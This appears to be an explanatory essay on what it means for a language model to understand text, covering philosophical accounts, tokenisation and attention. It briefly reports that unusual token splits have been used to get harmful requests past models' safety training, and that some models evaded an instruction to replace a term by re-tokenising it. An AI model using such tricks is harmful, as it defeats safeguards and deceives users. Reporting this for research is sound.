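# What It Means for a Language Model to Understand Its Input

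## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer system that predicts text one piece at a time. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether these systems understand the text people give them, partly because they mean different things by "understand". In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the AI researcher Keyon Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. A philosopher in the same article held that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world, as a person who says "It's raining" has usually felt rain.

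People disagree about whether AI systems understand even when the systems perform well. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede complain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs give people no insight. Their worry is about human understanding, which leaves open whether the system that found the proof understood it. The proof's correctness settles that question only for someone who already believes that understanding consists in getting such results.

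### Inside a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a narrow technical definition of a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the book's example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and very little to "of". To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and predicts again. It answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely after that. Strictly, a model reads and writes tokens, which are fixed pieces of text, often a word or part of a word.

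A language model makes its predictions with a neural network, a large collection of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, called a vector, multiplies them by numbers of its own, called weights, and outputs a single number. Designers arrange the units in layers, and each layer turns the vectors it receives into new vectors and passes them to the next. The first vectors represent the tokens of the input, and the network computes its probabilities from the last ones. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, has a total of 405 billion weights and similar adjustable numbers.

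A program sets those numbers through training. In the first and longest stage, the program shows the network enormous amounts of text and has it guess each next token. After each wrong guess, the program shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. In three shorter stages, developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, on pairs of responses where people or another model chose the one they preferred, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

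None of these stages specifies what the vectors between input and output must contain. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* against people who infer from the training task that a model can only be matching word statistics. We can learn little from the task about how the network carries it out, so researchers have to look at the intermediate vectors. An intermediate vector is an internal representation if it carries information about something and later processing can use that information. One example would be a vector that differs depending on whether a text is about rivers or money, and that later layers can use to choose the next word.

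### The words, the writer and the subject

A reader of the sentence "Ana fished from the bank until it flooded" has to work out what "bank" and "it" mean. "Bank" can mean the edge of a river or a financial institution, and "fished" strongly suggests the river. "It" most likely refers to the bank, the only thing the sentence names that could flood, though a reader might also take it to mean the river, which the sentence never mentions. These choices affect what else the reader infers. On the ordinary reading, Ana was outdoors and the rising water probably made her move. If the bank is a branch office, she was fishing from a building, which would be very odd, and the water came inside.

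Researchers have turned both tasks into tests. Choosing the sense of a word is called word sense disambiguation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models clustered near 95% when they could pick from a supplied list of dictionary senses. On the hard cases, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately (0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Merging the finest senses into broader ones raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. Nobody has trouble with a broad distinction like the one between a river bank and a bank that holds money. For the finest distinctions, there may be no single correct reading for a model to match, which is a problem for any definition of understanding that relies on one.

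Finding what "it" stands for is an example of coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same thing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person.

A reader can get all of this right and still miss what the writer meant. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes a conversation with three variables: the meaning the speaker intends, the utterance the speaker produces, and the meaning the listener infers. The utterance depends on context as well as intention, because speakers leave out what the context makes plain. Suppose Ana works at a branch office on the waterfront and a colleague writes the sentence as a joke about her lunch breaks. Someone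 who pictures a grassy riverside has read the English competently but misunderstood the colleague. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the speaker's intention determines what a word refers to in such cases, so whether "bat" in a person's assertion refers to the animal or the sporting equipment depends on which one the person had in mind.

Sometimes a listener cannot tell from the words alone what a speaker wants. If somebody asks for "the box" in a room with two boxes, the sensible reply is "Which one?" Jurafsky and Martin cite work from 2024 showing that language models tended to avoid such questions and act on wrong guesses about what their users wanted. A model with excellent English can still fail to understand a person in this way.

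One can also understand the subject matter, here rivers, floods and fishing. A child may fully understand the sentence and know what its writer meant without knowing why rivers flood. Philosophers who write about understanding usually mean understanding of a subject matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* leaves competence with words and their meanings to philosophers of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes fields of study, states of affairs, institutions and other people among the things one can understand, and reports the philosopher John Greco's distinction between the thing understood and its representation. A good map of Midtown Manhattan helps its owner understand the streets, even if the owner understands nothing about the map's colours and fonts. Similarly, a language model might understand a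 river, a sentence or a person through its vectors, without the vectors themselves being what it understands.

### System, target and relation

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) builds these distinctions into a general question, "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target, both of which must be specified. S may be a whole class of systems, such as language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to the web, or the model together with the person who prompts it. Evidence about one of these systems does not necessarily apply to another. If a model solves a logic problem only when a person supplies the steps, the pair may understand the problem even though the model alone does not.

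Chen and colleagues sort the existing views of what "understand" means into two core accounts. The first holds that understanding depends on a system's internal representations, its algorithms, or some internal model of the target. They call this account "model-based", where "model" means the internal model of the target, not a language model. One version, the similarity account, holds that understanding an input means having an internal representation similar enough to an ideal one. The second, the ability account, holds that understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever is inside it.

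Further requirements can be added to either account. Some philosophers require the right causal history. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". On the historical view, this is a judgement about strawberries because the training pictures in that class were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Other philosophers require experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, though she may know how to use the word.

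Some views combine the two core accounts. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to its target, and supports reliable prediction. He thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, though their understanding is fragmented and falls short of the scientific ideal.

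### A table and a formula

The accounts can disagree even when everybody accepts the same facts. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two simple systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, is a table of measurements: so many metres after one second, so many after two. The second, EQUATION, computes the distance *d* from the time *t* by the formula

*d* = ½ × *g* × *t*²

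where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. On a certain test LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the items and EQUATION on 76%. The table can win because real objects fall through air, which slows them; measurements include that effect and the formula leaves it out.

Two imaginary scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks the score is only evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance that produced the data. More rounds of the same test would not resolve their disagreement.

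On an internal account, Dr Decode is right. LOOK-UP holds a set of pairs, and nothing in it corresponds to the dependence of distance on the square of time. But the account has to say which internal properties count, and it has trouble with a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who misapplies the law whenever it comes up. Few would say that this person understands the law. An inner structure that makes no difference to behaviour seems to matter little, which leads many people towards an account based on abilities.

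Which system the ability account favours depends on the ability in question. LOOK-UP scores higher on this particular test, but EQUATION is better at predicting falls in general. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer if its entries cover only whole seconds. EQUATION's formula also works for the Moon if 9.8 is replaced with 1.6, whereas the table would need a new set of measurements. For many philosophers, being able to say what would happen if things were different is central to understanding. By that standard, an ability theorist can side with Dr Decode without considering what is inside either system.

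Causal history complicates the ranking again. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it is directly tied to real objects falling through air. Chen and colleagues allow that this might support a narrow claim of understanding, limited to those objects in those conditions. Crediting the table with understanding gravity would be too generous. The experience requirement gives no ready way to rank a table against a formula.

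The contrast between LOOK-UP and EQUATION has a close counterpart in the argument over language models. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by consulting a huge memorised table of inputs and outputs, and Beckmann and Queloz observe that sceptics in effect treat language models as approximations to it. Laboratory work on a phenomenon called "grokking" is directly relevant here. A network appears only to memorise its examples for a long stretch of training, then abruptly begins to get new cases right. Its internal complexity usually falls when this happens, and it has moved from something like LOOK-UP, a long list, to something like EQUATION, a short rule.

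Grokking shows that training can produce such a rule, but not that a given model uses one for a given task. Beckmann and Queloz expect memorised fragments, rough shortcuts and compact rules to coexist in the same system. They also distinguish between understanding concepts, facts and principles. A model might have a concept of a riverbank and register that Ana's has flooded without understanding why high water covers low ground.

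### Evidence and constitution

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether a test score amounts to understanding or is only evidence of it. A thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, but the fever is a condition of the body, and a thermometer held against a radiator will give the same reading. Test scores can mislead in the same way. In 2010, IBM claimed that its quiz-playing system Watson "understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity". Watson later failed badly in medicine, as Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) recounts.

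Around 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a more instructive test of understanding, built from pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the answer flips, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right only half the time. Levesque expected that a system would need common sense about objects and people to do much better. For some years none did, including the entrants in a 2016 competition. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on a standard set of these problems.

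Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, concluded that success on these sentences is no substitute for the ability to reason with common sense. Their conclusion carries weight because Davis and a co-author had helped create the test. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve the puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. The 2019 systems are long out of date, so their shortcomings are little evidence about today's models. But the lesson about inference still applies. Inferring common sense from a passing score depended on the assumption that nothing could pass without it, and that assumption was false.

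In later work, Porada found that language models did well on standard coreference tests but often failed when he changed the context slightly. He also found that the tests used competing definitions of coreference and ranked the same models differently.

A test broad enough to measure understanding would usually be too long to give in full, even if an ability theorist might reply that these are only complaints about bad tests. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding by a system's answers to every question within a chosen scope, and points out that any interesting scope contains too many questions, often infinitely many, to ask them all. An examiner can ask only a sample and must estimate the rest. Explanations help, since a good one answers many related questions at once. If a model reports that Ana's bank was a riverside and that the bank is what flooded, an ability theorist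 has seen a small part of what understanding the sentence would involve, and must infer the rest.

Someone who holds an internal account must instead infer the state that produced the model's answer from the answer itself. Reading the model's vectors directly reduces the need for inference but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues caution that the available techniques work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. A researcher who finds the riverside sense of "bank" in a vector also still has to show that the model's answer depended on it.

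## What does a model receive when it is given text?

The neural network inside a language model receives numbers rather than letters or words. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number, its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network then uses each number to look up the token's first vector, called its embedding.

### From bytes to tokens

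Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, UTF-8, an English letter or a space takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. "Bank" is the sequence 66, 97, 110, 107, and "bank" is the same except that it begins with 98. A model that used single bytes as its tokens would need a vocabulary of only 256 entries, but its sequences would be very long. Whole words would make the sequences short, but no list of words is complete, because people keep producing new names, compounds and typing errors.

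In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) proposed the compromise that most language models still use. They applied byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method from 1994, within words. The algorithm starts from the smallest units, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which leaves frequent words whole and rare words split into pieces.

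Their sample program runs on a corpus with four different words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (The program also marks the end of each word, but the run below omits these marks.) At the start, every letter is a separate unit. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six times in "newest" and three times in "widest". The pair "s" and "t" also occurs nine times, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the pair it encountered first.

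| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

To split new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. It splits "lowest", which is not in the corpus, into "low" and "est". These pieces happen to be a root and an ending, but the algorithm only counts pairs, and many of the pieces it produces have no meaning.

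Real vocabularies result from a great many such merges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the company's openly released models. A few of these tokens mark where a chat message begins or who wrote it, and stand for no text. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a vocabulary of 248,320 entries for Qwen3.8, a more recent Chinese model.

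Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. With a vocabulary of this size, "Ana fished from the bank until it flooded" would probably become nine tokens: "Ana", " fish", "ed", " from", " the", " bank", " until", " it" and " flooded". The most common words almost certainly have their own entries, but "fished" and "flooded" may be whole in one tokeniser and split in another. The number for " bank" is the same whether Ana was at a riverside or a branch office, so it doesn't indicate which sense the writer meant.

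### What the numbers hide

A token's number is an arbitrary label, so the network has to learn that "Bank", " bank" and " banks" are related from how people use them. Land and Meister (2026) point out in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that one word can have six entries: lower case, capitalised and all capitals, each with or without a space in front. In an older OpenAI vocabulary, the common English words stored whole had 4.2 forms on average. Some words are a single token in one form and several in another. For example, " together" may be one token while "together", without the space, is split into "to" and "gether".

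The duplication seems to do little harm. Land and Meister trained small models with a tokeniser that marks word boundaries and capitals separately, so that most forms of a word share an entry. They took the idea from attempts to reverse-engineer the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude models. Prediction improved by at most about 1% in English and 1.7% in Russian, and not measurably in Korean. Separate entries can also be useful. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024) notes that " he" with a space is usually the pronoun, while "he" without one may be part of "breathe".

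Digits are a more serious case. The tokeniser of Llama 3.1 groups them in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0", where a person would write 1,000,000. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave the 8-billion-parameter version a thousand additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. It got 36.5% right with the usual grouping and 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right. They changed only the grouping, so it must have caused about half of the model's errors, though this is a small model from 2024.

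### Counting letters

For years, people who doubted that language models understand anything asked them how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The leading models now answer correctly, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on that question. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still gave wrong answers to small variations, such as "strawberry" misspelt with an extra "r". These failures were hand-picked, so they don't show an error rate, and newer models have since replaced all three.

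Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a current model of moderate size, on CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling words and manipulating their letters. It scored 75.2% when it answered immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can do better, because it can spell the word with one letter per token and then work on the letters.

The usual explanation for these errors, that the model receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens rather than as individual letters, is incomplete. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of the times it occurs in each token. If the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", the counts for "r" are 1, 0 and 2, which makes 3. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up.

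Models also seem to have trouble with the counting itself. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The best, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but found a letter's position only about 64% of the time. The number of tokens in a word barely correlated with whether the models counted correctly (−0.05 on average). Word length and higher counts had stronger negative correlations with accuracy (−0.21 and −0.31). Chunking seemed to matter more for finding positions, where the models did worse if the letter was inside a long token.

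Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 words with each letter as a separate token. Its counting accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so about four fifths of the errors remained. This may understate the harm from tokenisation, since the model had hardly ever been given words split this way. Some small models don't appear to count at all. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1".

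### Uneven splits and rare tokens

BPE gives the most entries to whatever was most common in the text it counted, which has usually been English. Researchers measure the effect with the "tokenisation premium", the number of tokens a sentence needs in some language divided by the number its English translation needs. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Newer vocabularies are much fairer, but not equally so. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Every non-English language it tested needed more tokens than English.

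Customers who pay by the token therefore pay more to use Bengali, and their text fills up the model's limited input sooner. It is less clear that heavy splitting makes models understand a language worse. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites a study of 16 African languages in which more tokens per word went with lower accuracy. But languages that tokenisers split heavily tend to have little training text, which would lower accuracy anyway. More tokens are not always worse, either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that its new tokeniser improved how the model processes text, though the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens.

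Some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in training. In their German-English work, Sennrich and colleagues found that "safeguar" had become an entry as an intermediate step towards "safeguard", but was never used as a token once the tokeniser had merged the longer word. The embedding of such an entry gets few or no corrections in training, so it carries little information. If the token appears in a prompt, the model may produce nonsense. Researchers call such tokens "glitch tokens", and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces them to rarity in the training text.

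*From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the under-trained tokens it studied in StarCoder2, a programming model from 2024, were variable names or parts of them. A large software project can repeat a name so often that the name gets its own entry in the model's vocabulary, although almost nobody else uses it. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs glitch tokens without changing the model, by splitting the text around them differently. If this works, the model could already handle the word, and the problem was with its vocabulary entry.

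### The same text, split differently

Any text can be split into tokens in many ways. " cat" can be one token, or a space and "cat", or " c" and "at". The tokeniser always picks the same split, so training includes almost no others. By using a different split, researchers can change a model's input without changing any characters in the text.

Zheng and colleagues did so with three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. They split each prompt either at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows the share of its normal score that each model kept.

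| Model | Test material | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | mainly English | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | mainly English | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | mainly English | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 76.2% | 59.0% |

These results are evidence against the idea that language models are giant tables of memorised inputs. A table indexed by token sequences would have no entry for most of these prompts, yet the models still answered most of the questions they could answer before. They did lose some accuracy, and Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Extra training on varied splits of only English text also made the models steadier in other languages.

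Zheng and colleagues ran two further tests on oddly split words. When asked to repeat such a word, Llama 3.1 gave the right word 92% of the time. When asked which of two words contained a misspelling, where one was misspelt and the other only oddly split, it was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So it recovered the word but could not reliably tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake. Before they were trained on instructions and responses, models in the same family also imitated the supposed mistakes, writing things like "Yoou" and "haviin". That training removed most of this behaviour.

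The network also partly evens out the differences between splits in its internal vectors. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared the vectors that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 computed at the end of a prompt when the prompt was split in different ways. During training, the vectors moved closer together in every layer but the last, though they never became identical. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that early layers put split words back together, which appears to be part of the reason. The remaining differences can make the model's behaviour better or worse. Jain and colleagues found programming problems that the model solved only under an unusual split, while other researchers have used unusual splits to get harmful requests past a model's safety training.

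When a model writes, it can also change the tokens without changing the text. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that were supposed to replace a term but produced the same one from different tokens, such as "H" and "IV" for "HIV".

### Models without a fixed tokeniser

If tokenisation held back understanding in general, models that read bytes directly should understand more. Their main difficulty is length, since English text has about four times as many bytes as tokens. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) shortens the sequence by grouping bytes into "patches" of varying size. The system decides where patches begin by estimating how hard each next byte is to predict. The "d" after "floode" is easy to predict, so it can join the patch before it, whereas the first letter of a new word is usually hard to predict and likely to start a new patch. Smaller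 networks convert bytes into patches and back, and the large main network processes the patches.

Their models matched token-based ones at sizes up to 8 billion parameters, and improved faster with size when given the same amount of compute to run. H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries together with the rest of the model, instead of using a separate rule.

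Zhang and colleagues eliminated grouping by deleting every merged entry from the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, which left 256 bytes and a small number of special symbols. They then trained the model further on several gigabytes of text. Its score rose from 75.2% to 84.0% on CUTE, and from 81.6% to 93.9% on a similar test in Chinese. On general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, it mostly matched the original or fell 4 to 6 points behind. It also lost some facts about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes, and it produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed.

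The gains were almost entirely in tasks about letters and characters, which suggests that tokens had not limited the model much on other tasks. But the converted model kept what it had learned while reading tokens, so the test does not fully isolate their effect. Models trained on bytes from the start are better evidence, and they suggest that the main difference is the amount of computing required. *Byte Language Models* (2026) found that byte models predicted text better than token models of the same size, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computing.

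### Not understanding and not being shown

Someone who hears Ana's sentence read aloud cannot tell whether "bank" had a capital letter, but this doesn't mean they misunderstood the sentence, because the sound never carried that information. Language models can be in the same position. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of Tucano, a Brazilian model, covers other scripts so poorly that its tokeniser replaces up to half of some texts with a single "unknown" token. A wrong answer about such a text is not evidence about what the model understands, because much of the text never reached it.

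Spelling is a less clear-cut case. The token " bank" always stands for the same letters, so no information is lost, but the model has to learn which letters those are, as a person who learned a language by ear has to learn its spelling. To find out what caused an error, researchers can supply the missing property and ask again. Right-aligning the digits fixed about half of Llama's arithmetic errors, so the form of the input caused those. Separating the letters fixed only a fifth of its counting errors, and the rest seem to be failures to use information that was in the input.

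The sense of "bank" differs from both because the input contains the evidence for it. "Fished" and "flooded" are there, each as one token or several, and a human reader has the same evidence. If a model places Ana in a branch office, the tokeniser didn't cause the error.

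## How do embeddings and attention turn tokens into a reading of the text?

A language model has to combine the token " bank" with the words around it to determine which kind of bank Ana fished from. Most current models do this with a type of neural network called a transformer. The usual version for generating text, the decoder-only transformer, works from left to right and predicts the next token.

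### From a token to a prediction

The model starts with the embedding of each token. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. These numbers stay fixed after training, so " bank" has the same embedding in every sentence.

Attention, the operation that combines tokens, does not account for word order, so models must encode it separately. Klein (2025) illustrates this in *What Do Language Models Model?* with the phrase "cats eat fish and". If a transformer with no position information, in which every token can influence every other, continues this phrase with "rats", it will also continue "fish eat cats and" with "rats". Some models avoid this by adding a vector for the token's position to each embedding. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their positions. The comparison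 then reflects how far apart two tokens are.

From here on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes changes and adds them to this vector. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each makes two additions at every position. The first is from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The second is from a feed-forward layer, which uses only the vector already at that position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The function in the middle allows the feed-forward layer to respond to a combination, such as a bank together with a flood, as well as to each part separately.

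To predict the next token, the model uses only the last layer's vector at the last position. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the calculation as

*p* = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*))

where *h* is that vector, "norm" rescales it to a standard size, and *W* is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying by *W* gives every token a score. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are probabilities that add up to 1. After "Ana fished from the", tokens such as " bank", " boat" and " pier" should all score well.

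### How attention changes "bank"

The formula for attention is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The model multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a query encodes what information would be useful at a position, a key encodes what kind of information the position has, and a value is the information it passes on. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of these vectors, with one row per position. *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The small T means the rows of *K* become columns, so the entries line up. The resulting score is large when a query and a key point in similar directions. *d* is the number of entries in each query and key, and dividing by √*d* stops vectors with many entries from producing extreme scores. Softmax turns the scores for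 each query into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by *V* gives a weighted average of the values.

As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for finance and the second for rivers, and "bank" starts at (1, 1), halfway between its two senses. Suppose also that "fished" is a single token and that only its key matches the query at "bank".

| Token | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
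|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| fished | 2 | 7.39 | 0.65 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.30) |
| from | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bank | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Attention adds (0, 1.30) to the vector at "bank", which becomes (1, 2.30) and points more closely along the river axis. The cosine of the angle between the vector and that axis is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. The cosine rises from 1/√2, or about 0.71, to 2.30 divided by the vector's new length of 2.51, or about 0.92.

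The finance number is still 1, so attention has outweighed the financial sense without deleting it. If "borrowed" replaced "fished" and had a value of (2, 0), the same weights would give (2.30, 1). Without scaling, "fished" would have a score of 4 if *d* is 4, and it would take 93% of the weight, leaving little for the other words.

Real models do this with thousands of dimensions, and each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the vectors for an ambiguous word in different contexts, layer by layer, in three models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. They partly converged again in the late layers, even though the models' next-word predictions differed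 most there. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports that interventions on the layers confirmed the pattern. Judging a model's grasp of "bank" by the last layer's vectors alone would therefore underestimate that grasp.

### Rebuilding words from pieces

If the tokeniser has split "fished" into " fish" and "ed", the model has to combine them before it can use the word. Researchers call this detokenisation, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to work from 2022.

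Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives whole, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer they checked which embedding was closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. With misspelt words, it was that of the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time.

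Longer words such as "unhappiness" have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the method did not work with a vector from any layer.

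Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a meaning related to the whole word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are small predictors, to identify a token and its neighbours from the model's vectors. At the last piece of a word, the probes could soon no longer reliably identify the earlier pieces or even that piece itself. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network has replaced the pieces with a single unit of meaning.

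*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies which parts of the network join the pieces of a word. Llama 2 7B assembles "po" and "or" into "poor" well, but has trouble assembling "err" and "or" into "error". When Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the late vector resembled "poor" instead of "error". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between a failed assembly and a successful one. For words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward layer combines the two.

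They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. It took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector. The joining can also fail. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed the model's predictions, but when the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had begun a new word. The method requires a whole-word vector for comparison, so it can't be applied to rare words and names that are always split into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments cover such words but give less detail about the mechanism.

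### Later words cannot change earlier vectors

For each position in a decoder-only transformer, the causal mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Training requires this mask because the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy that token from the input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the vector at each position therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point.

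In Ana's sentence the decisive clue, "fished", comes before "bank". In "The bank flooded" and "The bank lent Ana money" the clue comes after "bank", so the vectors at "bank" are the same in both sentences, in every layer. The network can use the clue only at the later words, which may reduce accuracy. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studied modal verbs, such as "must", which can express an obligation or a conclusion. Models that can use the words on both sides did better on the harder examples than models with a causal mask, and the study suggests that this was because they could use the words after the verb.

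Garden-path sentences are a stronger test, because they encourage a wrong reading before the clue arrives. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer, and have to reconsider at "ran". By then a language model has already computed its vectors for "the deer" and can't revise them.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether the wrong reading affects how models read later text. After a garden-path sentence, he gave the models a new fragment, "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly they preferred to read the baby as what the nurse washed. Across 22 models, the odds of that reading were about twice as high as after matched control sentences. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. Ding looked for this effect because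 human readers show a similar one.

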